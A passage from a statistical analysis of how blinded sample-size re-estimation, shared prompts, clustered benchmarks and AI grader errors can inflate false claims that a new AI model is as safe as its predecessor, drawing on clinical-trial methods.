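The first-order approximation for normal data also applies here: excess ≈ ½ × φ(z) × ρ × c × √t, where φ(z) is 0.103 for a 5% test, c is the relative spread of the pooled variance and t is the share of the final runs that comes from stage one. A count of rare events has a standard deviation of about the square root of its average. If stage one yields H₁ harmful outputs on average, c is therefore about 1/√H₁. The whole run yields H = H₁/t harmful outputs on average, so c × √t = 1/√H and

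excess ≈ ½ × φ(z) × ρ/√H.

The number of prompts has dropped out of the calculation. For this purpose, a run with 50,000 prompts and 20 harmful outputs is as small as one with 500 prompts and 20 harmful outputs, because the safe outputs give the reviewer almost no information about how far the pooled rate is from its true value.

The sample size formula then fixes H. Both models together produce H = 2np harmful outputs, and n is K × 2p/m², so H = K × (2p/m)². At the boundary 2p is the sum of the two rates and m is their difference, which makes 2p/m equal to 1/ρ. Hence H = K/ρ², and

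excess ≈ φ(z) × ρ²/(2√K) = 0.0176 × ρ²,

or about 1.8 × ρ² percentage points.

| Boundary rate ÷ predecessor's rate (r) | ρ | Harmful outputs in the final run, both models | Runs per model if the predecessor's rate is 0.1% | False parity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | about 77 | about 25,650 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.50 | about 34 | about 8,550 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.67 | about 19 | about 3,200 | 5.8% |

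If the predecessor's rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the evaluators would need about a tenth as many runs, but the number of harmful outputs and the rates of false parity claims would hardly change.

The excess depends on how large the margin is relative to the predecessor's harm rate. With a harm rate of 5%, a margin of 2 percentage points gives boundary rates of 5% and 7%, and the false parity rate is only about 5.04%. With a harm rate of 0.5%, the same margin would allow the new model a harm rate of 2.5%, five times its predecessor's, as in the last row. Evaluators who fix a margin in percentage points before they know the harm rate can unintentionally choose one this large relative to it.

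The 5.8% in the last row is also the least reliable figure. If half of that row's 19 harmful outputs come from stage one, the pooled stage-one count varies by about a third from run to run. For normal data with a similar spread, the approximation gave little more than half of the simulated excess. A careful evaluator would compute the rate exactly or simulate it before relying on this figure.

The table is for a test with an error rate of exactly 5% at a fixed sample size, but the error rates of common tests for harm rates are off by as much as resizing would shift them. The usual normal-approximation test computes its standard error from the observed rates. When the new model happens to produce fewer harmful outputs than its true rate predicts, the observed difference shrinks. The standard error shrinks too, which makes a false claim even more likely. Allowing for this and for the skewness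 of the counts, we get fixed-size error rates of about 5.4%, 5.9% and 6.7% for the three rows.

The Farrington–Manning test instead computes the standard error assuming that the true difference equals the margin. By the same calculation, its error rates fall from about 4.9% to 4.6%. Summing the probabilities of all possible counts for the last row confirms both the 6.7% for the normal-approximation test and the 4.6% for Farrington–Manning. To first order, resizing adds its own excess to these rates. With a fivefold boundary, switching from the normal-approximation test to Farrington–Manning lowers the false parity rate by about 2 points, while not resizing lowers it by about 0.8.

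### What drug trials found for yes-or-no outcomes

Statisticians have studied blinded resizing from a pooled rate since the early 1990s and have found little cause for concern. In *Sample size recalculation for binary data in internal pilot study designs*, Friede and Kieser (2004) calculated the actual type I error rate of the chi-square test, the standard test for a difference between two proportions, with and without resizing. In *Blinded Sample Size Reestimation in Non-Inferiority Trials with Binary Endpoints*, Friede, Mitchell and Müller-Velten (2007) made the same comparison for non-inferiority trials.

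Baumann, Pilz and Kieser (2022) summarise both results in *blindrecalc*, which describes their software for planning such trials. In superiority trials, the error rates with and without resizing are very close. In non-inferiority trials, the test can exceed its nominal level even at a fixed sample size, and blinded resizing generally causes no further inflation.

This is consistent with the table above because the trials have much higher rates. In their 2008 talk, Friede and Kieser plotted error rates from the work with Mitchell and Müller-Velten for a margin of 10 percentage points and overall response rates from 30% to 70%. In that range, p(1−p) is nearly flat, so the two arms have almost the same variance. With equal groups, the correlation is about 0.10 at an overall rate of 30% and zero at 50%. The first-order approximation predicts an excess of at most about 0.01 percentage points over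 the nominal 2.5%, which is far too small to see on a graph. The published finding therefore gives no assurance about harm rates of 1% and a margin of 2 points.

The talk also shows what trialists gain from resizing. In a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, the investigators assumed that 70% of patients would respond and calculated that they needed 330 patients per group for 80% power. Only 42% responded overall (133 of 327 on the new drug and 141 of 326 on the old one). Because 42% is closer to one half than 70%, the outcomes varied more than planned and the power was only about 75%. Blinded resizing would have raised the expected total from 660 to about 755 and the power to 79.7%.

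An evaluator faces larger errors of this kind. Going from 70% to 42% raises p(1−p) by 16%, whereas going from an assumed harm rate of 1% to an actual rate of 2% almost doubles it. Rare harms therefore make resizing both more useful and more hazardous. The nearest trial literature may be on event counts, such as the number of flare-ups in patients with chronic lung disease. *Blinded Sample Size Reestimation with Negative Binomial Counts* (Friede and Schmidli, 2010) covers both superiority and non-inferiority trials with such counts.

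### Stopping on a narrow interval or on a count

The excess arises because the formula requires more runs when the pooled rate is high. Glimm and colleagues point out that a rule reducing the final sample size as the pooled variance rises would push the error rate below its nominal level. Drug trialists have little use for such a rule with continuous outcomes, but evaluators who count harmful outputs could easily adopt one.

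In the earlier example with true rates of 1% and 3%, suppose two plans each need about 500 runs per model on average. Under the first, the evaluators continue until the 95% confidence interval for the difference, computed from the pooled rate, is narrower than about ±1.7 points. Under the second, they continue until 20 harmful outputs have appeared across both models. If the new model by chance produces fewer harmful outputs than expected, and the pooled rate is 1.6% instead of 2%, the first plan stops early, after about 400 runs per model, and the evaluators keep a result that makes the new model look safer than it is. The second plan continues to about 625 runs per model, which gives the observed rate more time to move back toward the true rate.

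Reversing how the rule responds to the pooled count reverses the sign of the first-order approximation to the change in the false parity rate, but not its size. With 20 harmful outputs expected and a threefold boundary rate, stopping on the interval raises the false parity rate by about 0.6 percentage points compared with the same test at a fixed size. The count rule, which runs until 20 harmful outputs appear, lowers it by about the same amount. The count rule does not guarantee a 5% error rate, because the usual normal-approximation test has an error rate of about 6.2% here at a fixed size, and the rule lowers that only to about 5.7%.

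The count rule can also require many runs. If the pooled harm rate is 0.1%, it takes about 10,000 runs per model to reach the 20th harmful output, and if neither model produces a harmful output, the evaluation never ends. Evaluators would need to set a maximum number of runs, and an evaluation that reaches it can no longer add runs to make up for a count of harmful outputs that is low by chance.

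Both kinds of rule exist in trials of recurring events. *Event-Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* compares a design that sets a target number of events from planning assumptions with one that checks a blinded variance estimate every day from the sixth month and begins the analysis when the estimate reaches its target.

*Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) shows that if experimenters stop when the estimated variance of the treatment effect is small enough, the confidence interval reaches its intended coverage as the target width shrinks towards zero. Under the approximation here, the excess also falls to zero as harmful outputs accumulate, but evaluators need four times as many harmful outputs to halve it. Evaluations of rare harms often end with a few dozen harmful outputs or fewer, which is far from the theorem's limit, so the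 theorem doesn't show that the interval rule is sound for them.

### Adaptive run sizes in AI evaluation

Several recent methods let AI evaluators decide during a run how many outputs to collect. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes one for language models that write software. The evaluator runs a prompt a minimum number of times, then adds one run at a time until the confidence interval is narrower than a chosen width or the budget runs out. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sends the same safety prompts to a model many times and suggests stopping when the estimated failure rate stabilizes. Broadwater based the number of repetitions for the main comparison partly on an earlier calibration phase with a single model. A separate pilot like this cannot cause the excess described here if its outputs stay out of the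 final test.

The most developed tool is optstop, which Pilditch built at the UK AI Security Institute and described in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026). It stops a run when the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is narrower than a threshold, or when more data no longer narrows it much. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

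Pilditch defends stopping early on the principle that Bayesian conclusions depend on the data and the prior, not on the rule that ended data collection. But the false parity rate does depend on the stopping rule, because it measures how often a procedure errs over many repetitions. Pilditch similarly distinguishes an interval's width from its coverage. In one simulation with yes-or-no results, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. For an evaluator who based a parity claim on such intervals, this low coverage would be a larger problem than resizing.

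These methods analyze each model separately. The usual setting in optstop treats each combination of model and task as a separate group with its own stopping decision. No known study of AI evaluation resizes a comparison of two models from blinded, pooled results.

The error changes direction if the evaluators stop each model's run separately, when its own interval is narrow enough. Each run then tends to end early when that model happens to look safe. By the same first-order reasoning, each harm rate comes out too low by about 1/n on average, where n is the number of outputs in that model's run. For an interval of ±0.5 points, a predecessor with a 1% harm rate needs about 1,520 outputs and a new model with a 3% rate needs about 4,470. The predecessor's rate comes out about 0.07 points too low and the new model's about 0.02 points too low. The new model therefore looks slightly worse relative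 to its predecessor than it is, which makes a false parity claim less likely. An evaluator who switched from separate stopping to a blinded pooled review, perhaps to avoid bias, would replace this error with a small one in the new model's favour.

Evaluators can also fix the sample size in advance. *SafeStart* (2026) tests a way to limit the harm that can result when a language model uses fewer of its internal components, called experts, to save computing. The researchers assembled 889 harmful requests after freezing all settings. They set a margin of 3 percentage points and claimed non-inferiority if the upper end of a 90% interval for the change in harm rate was below that margin. The number of requests did not depend on any result, so none of the effects above could arise.

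### When no harmful output appears

All the approximations above assume at least a moderate number of harmful outputs. With very few, the normal approximation is much less accurate. Suppose the true harm rates are 0.5% for the predecessor and 1.5% for the new model, the margin is 1 point, and the evaluators have run 100 prompts on each. The probability that neither model produces a harmful output is 0.995¹⁰⁰ × 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

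Both observed rates are then zero, and so is the estimated standard error, so the normal-approximation interval for the difference runs from zero to zero. That is below any margin, and the evaluators declare the new model as safe as its predecessor. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns about this collapse in small evaluations. In its simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even when averaged over all possible success rates.

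The false parity rate in this example is higher than 13% because the test also declares parity when the predecessor produces one or more harmful outputs and the new model produces none. The test therefore falsely declares parity almost every time the new model produces no harmful outputs. That happens about 22% of the time, which is more than four times the test's nominal error rate of 5%.

In a blinded review, it is easy to miss that the sample-size formula fails when the pooled count of harmful outputs is zero. At the true pooled rate of 1%, the formula gives about 1,695 runs per model. One harmful output among the first 200 gives a pooled rate of 0.5% and a new size of about 850. But a count of zero gives a pooled variance of zero and a required sample size of zero, so the evaluators stop after 100 runs per model and declare parity with apparent certainty. A count of zero would occur about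 13% of the time, so the false parity rate would be at least 13% even if longer runs never led to a false claim. This is a much greater danger than the excess of a few tenths of a percentage point in the table.

Pilditch built a safeguard into optstop to prevent it from stopping too soon at low rates. When the estimated success rate is below a threshold, normally 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation with a success rate of about 1%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated a rate of 2.7%, compared with 0.65% in the full data. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Pilditch designed the safeguard for rare successes at difficult tasks, but the arithmetic is the same for rare harmful outputs.

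The evaluators also need a final test that still works when the count is zero. If a model has harm rate p, the probability of n clean outputs in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an exact 95% upper bound, which is approximately 3/n (the rule of three). For 100 clean outputs the exact bound is 2.95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays wide when the count is zero, or a simple Bayesian interval. For the same 100 outputs, their one-sided 95% upper limits are about 2.6% and 2.9%. All three limits allow an increase well above the 1-point margin, so the evaluators could not claim parity.

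The same bound gives the number of outputs needed when none is harmful. The increase in harm cannot exceed the new model's own harm rate, whatever the predecessor's rate is. If none of 299 outputs from the new model is harmful, the upper bound on its harm rate is just below 1%, which rules out an increase of 1 percentage point or more. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also calculates that 299 prompts are needed for a less than 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model whose harm rate is 1%, and traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the new model would need almost 3,000 outputs with none harmful.

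This test controls its error rate but has little power unless the new model is far safer than the margin requires. A new model with a harm rate of 0.5%, exactly as safe as its predecessor, would have only about a 22% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 299 runs. Clean runs are also weak evidence about relative changes in very rare harms. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, and the more harmful model is 77% as likely as the safer one to produce a clean result.

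## Two models given the same prompts and the same grader

Evaluators usually send the same prompts to both models and use one grader for all the outputs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), for example, tested six models on largely the same items, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that wraps a model in extra steps). It used blinded scoring and an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points. The calculations so far assumed that the two models' results are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. Neither assumption fits this design. The derivations below are our own except where we cite a source.

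### How often the models disagree

When both models answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which their grades differ help to show which model is safer. Let ψ be the disagreement rate, the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two outputs is harmful. Give each prompt a score of +1 if only the new model's output is harmful, −1 if only the predecessor's is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the observed difference in harm rates. If the models are equally safe, the score has variance ψ, so the required number of prompts is

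n = K × ψ/m², with K = 8.57 for 90% power, as before.

Suppose both models have a harm rate of 5% and the margin is 2 percentage points. With separate prompts, each model needs about 2,035 prompts. If the models share prompts and disagree on 3% of them, about 645 prompts are enough. If their failures are unrelated, the disagreement rate ψ is 9.5%, and sharing prompts doesn't reduce the number each model needs.

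Evaluators seldom know ψ in advance, and medical researchers have the same problem when they give two diagnostic tests to the same patients. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) describes a comparison of two ways to detect pancreatic cancer. The comparison needed from 186 to 598 patients, depending on how closely the two procedures' results matched.

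A blinded reviewer can count the disagreements without learning which model produced the harmful output in each. The count still carries some information about the difference. The square of the score is 1 for every disagreement and 0 otherwise, so the observed disagreement rate is the average squared score. The cube of the score equals the score itself, so at the boundary the covariance between the score and its square is m − mψ. The score has variance ψ − m² and its square has variance ψ(1−ψ). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

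ρ = m√(1−ψ) / √(ψ(ψ − m²)),

which is close to m/ψ when disagreements are rare.

The rest of the reasoning is the same as for separate prompts, with disagreements in place of harmful outputs. The final run contains about K/ρ² disagreements, and the excess is again about 1.8 × ρ² percentage points. The figures below are for a 2-point margin.

| Disagreement rate at the boundary (ψ) | Only the new model harmful | Only the predecessor harmful | ρ | Prompts needed | Excess false parity rate |
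|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 0.20 | about 2,140 | 0.07 points |
| 6% | 4% | 2% | 0.33 | about 1,285 | 0.2 points |
| 3% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.67 | about 645 | 0.8 points |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 1.00 | about 430 | 1.8 points |

Sharing prompts therefore reduces the resources the evaluation needs but increases the excess. The excess is about 0.8 points with shared prompts and a 3% disagreement rate, compared with about 0.04 points with separate prompts and boundary rates of 5% and 7%.

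The last row describes an update that introduces new harms and removes none. Every disagreement counts against the new model, so the number of disagreements reveals the exact observed difference even in a blinded review. The approximation is also least accurate here, because the run contains only about nine disagreements. For a review after 214 prompts, summing the binomial probabilities gives a false parity rate of about 11% with the usual normal-approximation test, compared with about 7% for a fixed sample size. The true excess is therefore nearer 4 points than 1.8.

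### What the diagnostic accuracy study tested

One simulation study seems to contradict this result. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) modelled trials that give two diagnostic tests to the same patients. Once a trial has recruited the smallest number of patients it could need, blinded reviewers re-estimate how common the disease is and how often the two tests disagree, then reset the sample size. The study found no inflation of the type I error rate in 19 paired scenarios, with 10,000 simulated trials each.

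Its main results concern superiority, where the margin and ρ are both zero, so the derivation above also predicts no inflation. The finding therefore doesn't extend to parity claims.

Stark and colleagues also simulated non-inferiority trials and describe the results, reported in a supplement, as comparable. But these simulations could hardly have revealed an error rate that was a few tenths of a percentage point too high. A new test had to succeed on both sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. When both null hypotheses are true and each is wrongly rejected 5% of the time, both are wrongly rejected together only about 0.25% of the time. The simulation's margin of error was about 0.1 percentage points, so the error rate on each measure would have had to rise to about 5.9% before the joint rate moved outside that margin.

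The paper also argues that the type I error rate cannot rise "by definition", because the review does not reveal the new test's accuracy. Friede and Kieser showed in 2003 that blinding alone does not rule out an increase. McCray and colleagues are more cautious. They found error rates of 5.0% in their main superiority simulations of 100,000 trials each. They suggest extending their method to non-inferiority but do not test this.

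### Prompts that come in clusters

The formula for n assumes that each prompt adds independent evidence, but benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, wrote two Chinese queries for each of 269 risk points in a safety policy. They then disguised these queries in 21 ways to produce 8,877 more, about 33 for each risk point. If a new model handles one risk worse than its predecessor, it will probably fail on several versions of the same query.

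Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) warn in *Beyond Point Estimates* that analysts who ignore such clusters get confidence intervals that are too narrow and too many type I errors. If each cluster has k prompts and any two scores within it have a correlation of w, the variance of the average score is 1 + (k−1)w times what it would be if the scores were independent. With 33 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 2.6. The true standard error is then about 1.6 times the one the evaluators calculate, and the false parity rate is about 15% instead of 5%. Adding more clusters of the same kind does not lower this rate.

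Hong and colleagues solve this by summing the results within each cluster and measuring how much the totals vary between clusters. Their method includes a non-inferiority test for two models on the same data. It needs a reasonably large number of independent clusters, and the 8,877 queries provide at most 269.

A blinded reviewer has a harder task than the final analyst because the correction depends on whether disagreements within a cluster tend to favour the same model, and the reviewer can't tell this from the disagreement rate. The reviewer could work it out from results labelled A and B, but FDA would call that a comparative review. The alternative is to take the correlation from an earlier evaluation and fix its value before the run begins.

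### Benchmarks with no new prompts

A trial can recruit more patients if it needs them, but a benchmark has a fixed number of prompts. If a benchmark has 500 prompts and the re-estimated sample size is 1,285, the evaluators may decide to run each prompt several times, since language models usually give varied answers to the same prompt.

Repeated runs show more precisely how the models behave on the same prompts, but not how they would behave on others. Suppose ψ is 6%, and half of the score's variance comes from lasting differences between prompts and half from chance variation between runs. Running each of 500 prompts three times produces 1,500 pairs of outputs. The variance of the average score is 0.03/500 + 0.03/1,500, the same as for 750 different prompts run once each. Even unlimited runs of the 500 prompts could not give a more precise average than 1,000 different prompts run once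 each. Evaluators who treat the 1,500 pairs as independent have a false parity rate of about 12%.

This matters only if the parity claim extends beyond the benchmark. If the claim is only about the average harm rate on those 500 prompts, the lasting differences between prompts add no uncertainty, and the same test has a false parity rate of about 1%. But a statement that a new model is as safe as its predecessor normally also covers the other prompts users will send.

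### How grading errors shrink the difference

Using the same grader for both models may seem to make its mistakes harmless, because they affect both harm rates. In fact they cancel only in part. Let the grader's sensitivity be the share of harmful outputs that it catches, and its false-positive rate the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the standard formula, which for harm rates is

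observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Subtracting one model's rate from the other's leaves

observed difference = J × true difference, where J = sensitivity − false-positive rate.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that flags outputs at random has a J of 0. When J is between 0 and 1, the models look more alike than they are.

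Clinical researchers know this effect well. According to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, misclassifying a yes-or-no outcome equally often in both arms biases a trial towards finding no effect. That bias makes a real benefit harder to prove in a superiority trial, and it makes a false claim of non-inferiority easier in a non-inferiority trial. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), on safety models for drug discovery, makes the same point about tests that try to rule out a difference above a positive threshold.

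Suppose the true harm rates are 2% for the predecessor and 4% for the new model. With a margin of 2 points, a parity claim would be false. The grader catches 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones.

| | Predecessor | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 2.00% | 4.00% | 2.00 points |
| Harmful outputs caught | 1.40% | 2.80% | 1.40 points |
| Safe outputs wrongly flagged | 0.98% | 0.96% | −0.02 points |
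| Observed harm rate | 2.38% | 3.76% | 1.38 points |

A blinded reviewer would not notice the grader's errors, because the missed harms and false flags almost cancel in the pooled rate, which is 3.07% instead of 3%. At this rate, an analysis that treats the samples as independent needs about 1,275 prompts per model. The standard error of the difference is then 0.68 points, so the evaluators claim parity if the observed difference is below 2 − 1.645 × 0.68, or about 0.88 points. The observed difference centres on 1.38 points and falls below 0.88 about 23% of the time.

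Blinded resizing adds less than 0.1 points to this rate. The grader adds about 18, and collecting more data makes its effect worse:

| Prompts per model | Standard error | False parity rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,275 | 0.68 points | 23% |
| 2,550 | 0.48 points | 36% |
| 5,100 | 0.34 points | 57% |
| 10,200 | 0.24 points | 82% |

Using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the observed difference, but that difference really is below the margin, at 1.38 points. So with enough prompts, the evaluators are almost certain to claim parity for a model with twice its predecessor's harm rate.

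### How accurate AI graders are

The example generalises because any evaluation sized for 90% power has a standard error of about m/2.93, whatever the harm rate and whether or not the models share prompts. Grading errors reduce the difference by (1−J) × m, which is 2.93 × (1−J) standard errors. The false parity rate is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 2.93 × (1−J) − 1.645. This formula can convert the results of published audits of AI graders into false parity rates.

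Some graders catch nearly all harmful outputs. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safeguard for models that process audio, compared its grader with human labels on 500 outputs. The grader missed 3 of 186 harmful outputs and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, the grader caught 79 of 83 unsafe responses and flagged 35 of 772 safe ones when the agents had no memory. When the agents had memory, it caught 175 of 177 unsafe responses and flagged 112 of 678 safe ones.

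*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also found that AI graders tend to flag safe responses as unsafe.

| Audit | Harmful outputs caught | Safe outputs flagged | J | Implied false parity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 95% | 5% | 0.91 | 9% |
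| *SARSteer* | 98% | 14% | 0.85 | 12% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 99% | 17% | 0.82 | 13% |

The last column assumes that a grader makes the same errors on both models and that its error rates in the audit apply to the whole run. Even with the best of these graders, the rate of false claims is nearly double the nominal 5%.

Graders can also miss harmful outputs. Yang and colleagues tested seven graders on responses to their disguised queries, and all seven caught fewer unsafe responses when the disguise was an acrostic, which hides a message in, for example, the first character of each line. J cannot exceed sensitivity, so a grader that caught only half of the harmful outputs would have a false parity rate of about 43% or more. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, found that graders based on Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more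 often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses.

Developers sometimes make graders strict on purpose. *AILuminate* (2025), an earlier MLCommons benchmark, designed its graders to let as few unsafe outputs through as possible, because such outputs are rare and easy to miss. A strict grader is useful for finding harms or for setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. It does not protect a comparison between two models, because each extra percentage point of false flags lowers J as much as a point of missed harms. *SARSteer* defends its strict grader on the grounds that it can only understate how much the safeguard improves safety, but understating the difference between two systems can make a false parity claim look true.

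### When the grader treats the models differently

A grader's error rates can also depend on which model it is grading. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked several safety graders against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of request. Fiedler found large differences when AI graders marked exam answers. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.

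*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how a good overall score can hide such differences. The study compared how often models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different prompts. The grader's F1 score, a common measure of overall accuracy, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. In one comparison, the difference was 9.3 points according to the grader and 2.3 according to a stronger reference grader, also an AI model.

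For rare harms, differences in the false-positive rate matter most, because nearly all outputs are safe. In the worked example, a one-point change in the grader's sensitivity to the new model's harms moves the observed difference by only 0.04 points, while a one-point change in the false-positive rate moves it by almost one point, or half the margin. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of the predecessor's safe outputs and 1% of the new model's, the observed difference falls to 0.4 points and the false parity rate rises to about 76%.

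An ordinary change in style could have this effect. All 43 of the safe outputs that the *SARSteer* grader wrongly flagged began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the dangerous topic harmlessly. A new model that refused more briefly would probably trigger fewer false flags and look safer than it is. A wordier model might trigger more of them and fail a parity test that it should pass.

The choice of grader can determine the conclusion. Gringras found that using a keyword-based classifier instead of an AI grader would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

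### Correcting for grading errors

Evaluators can correct for the shrinkage if they know how often the grader errs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing whether one model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. It estimates the grader's error rates from a small set of human-labelled outputs, converts the limit into the failure rate the grader would report for a model exactly at that limit, and makes the test stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates.

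If the grader treats both models alike, evaluators can apply the same idea to a difference by multiplying the margin by J. In the worked example, they would test against 1.38 points instead of 2, which brings the false parity rate back to about 5% if they know J exactly. At 1,275 prompts per model, power falls from 90% to about 65%. Restoring 90% power takes about 2,680 prompts per model.

Estimating J is difficult when harms are rare. A random sample of 500 outputs with a 3% harm rate contains only about 15 harmful ones, so a sensitivity estimate of 70% would be uncertain by roughly ±23 points. The evaluators could label more of the outputs that look harmful, but would then have to weight the results to match the full run. Crayton's grader had an F1 score of 0.669 on a sample chosen for difficulty, compared with 0.916 on the balanced one.

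The labelled sample also needs outputs from both models. Fiedler shows that when evaluators estimate a grader's errors on one model's outputs and use that estimate to correct another model's scores, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model with high confidence.

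## Reviewers who can infer the difference despite blinding

In the calculations so far, the reviewer knows only a pooled rate or variance and puts it into a formula. A reviewer who sees more of the data may be able to work out which results came from which arm. Żebrowska and colleagues calculated how much this could raise a drug trial's error rate even if nobody opens the treatment codes.

### A second outcome that reveals the arms

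They consider a superiority trial with a one-sided significance level of 2.5% and a review after 144 patients. The drug has no effect on the main outcome, so any positive result is false. But it does affect a second outcome, such as a blood test result. The reviewer sees both outcomes for every patient, without treatment labels, and may then choose any sample size for stage two.

If the drug lowers a certain blood count, a patient with a low count probably received the drug. The reviewer can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that each patient received it, given their results, and use these probabilities in place of the missing labels to estimate the difference in the main outcome. This works even if the blood count and the main outcome are unrelated within each arm.

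Their example is fingolimod, a drug for multiple sclerosis that lowers the number of lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell). The average count is about 1.8 billion per litre on placebo and 0.55 billion on the drug, a difference of four standard deviations, so the two groups hardly overlap. An estimate of the drug's effect on relapses based on the guessed labels would have a correlation of at least 0.97 with the estimate based on the real ones. Guessing from the total white cell count, which separates the groups less well, would give a correlation between 0.68 and 0.96.

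To find the highest possible error rate, Żebrowska and colleagues assume that the reviewer always picks the stage-two sample size that makes a false positive most likely. This rule is easiest to follow when the reviewer knows for certain which arm is which. We calculated the figures below for a 5% test. Z₁ is the stage-one result in standard errors, with positive values favoring a false claim.

| Stage-one result (Z₁) | Worst-case choice of final size | Chance of a false claim |
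|---|---|---|
| 1.645 or more | Stop at once | 100% |
| 1.2 | 1.9 times stage one | 13% |
| 0.5 | 10.8 times stage one | 5.9% |
| 0 or less | As large as possible | 5% |

A reviewer who can infer the difference keeps a significant result, adds the amount of data that gives a promising result the best chance of reaching significance, and adds so much data to a bad result that it barely counts. Averaged over all stage-one results, the error rate is α + ¼ × exp(−z²/2), where α is the nominal level and z its cut-off. This is 11.5% for a 5% test and 6.2% for a 2.5% test. Żebrowska and colleagues also found a maximum of 6.2% for a blinded reviewer when the two outcomes are perfectly correlated within each arm and the drug affects the second, so blinding gives no protection in that case.

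For the fingolimod trial, they assumed a review after 400 patients and got these maximum error rates, again for a nominal 2.5%:

| Second outcome | Any stage-two size | Stage two limited to 200–1,600 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphocyte count | 5.4–5.9% | 3.5–3.6% |
| Total white cell count | 4.1–5.4% | 3.1–3.5% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about how closely each blood count is related to relapses. Limits on the sample size remove more than half of the excess because the reviewer can no longer stop at once after a lucky start or add enough data to outweigh an unlucky one.

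The maximum error rate also depends on how the trial allocates patients. Many trials use small blocks, each with equal numbers of patients from the two arms. In a block of two, one patient received the drug and the other did not, so evidence about which treatment one patient received is also evidence about the other's. The maximum error rate was highest for blocks of two, fell as the blocks grew, and was lowest with simple random allocation. Blocking made almost no difference if the reviewer did not use the block size.

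### Why these are upper bounds

A reviewer is unlikely to follow the worst-case rule by accident, because it requires knowing how the drug affects the second outcome, computing a probability for every patient and wanting a false positive. Żebrowska and colleagues do not question the usual practice of resizing a superiority trial with a fixed formula based on the pooled variance or event rate. A formula that ignores the second outcome gives the same sample size whether or not anyone has guessed the labels.

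They warn that if the protocol merely allows a blinded change of sample size, or the investigators depart from their own rule, nobody can calculate the actual error rate, only the upper bound. The actual rate depends on what the investigators would have done with data they never saw. For example, the investigators might keep the planned size unless a change would help them, and then find a scientific argument for the change. The error rate would rise even if each argument were sound.

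### What identifies a model

Evaluators comparing two AI models have many second outcomes, since every output has a length, a style and a response time. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written a text, with 97.1% accuracy. A new model is usually more like its predecessor than like a rival's model, so the nearest comparison in their study is between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, where accuracy ranged from 63% to 86%, depending on the pair.

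We can convert this accuracy into a correlation by scoring each harmful output +1 if it came from the new model and −1 if it came from the predecessor. With equal numbers of runs, the total score is proportional to the observed difference in harm rates. A reviewer who guesses the source correctly with probability a can compute a second total from the guesses. For each output, the product of the true and guessed scores is +1 with probability a and −1 otherwise, so it averages 2a − 1. When harms are rare, both totals have a variance equal to the expected number of harmful outputs, so their correlation is also 2a − 1.

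A reviewer who is right 63% of the time therefore has an estimate that correlates at 0.26 with the observed difference. The pooled count alone correlates at 0.33 when the boundary rate is twice the predecessor's. At 86% accuracy, the reviewer's correlation is about 0.7, close to the lower figure for white cell counts in the fingolimod example. These accuracies come from classifiers trained on 10,000 texts per model, and a person skimming outputs would probably do worse.

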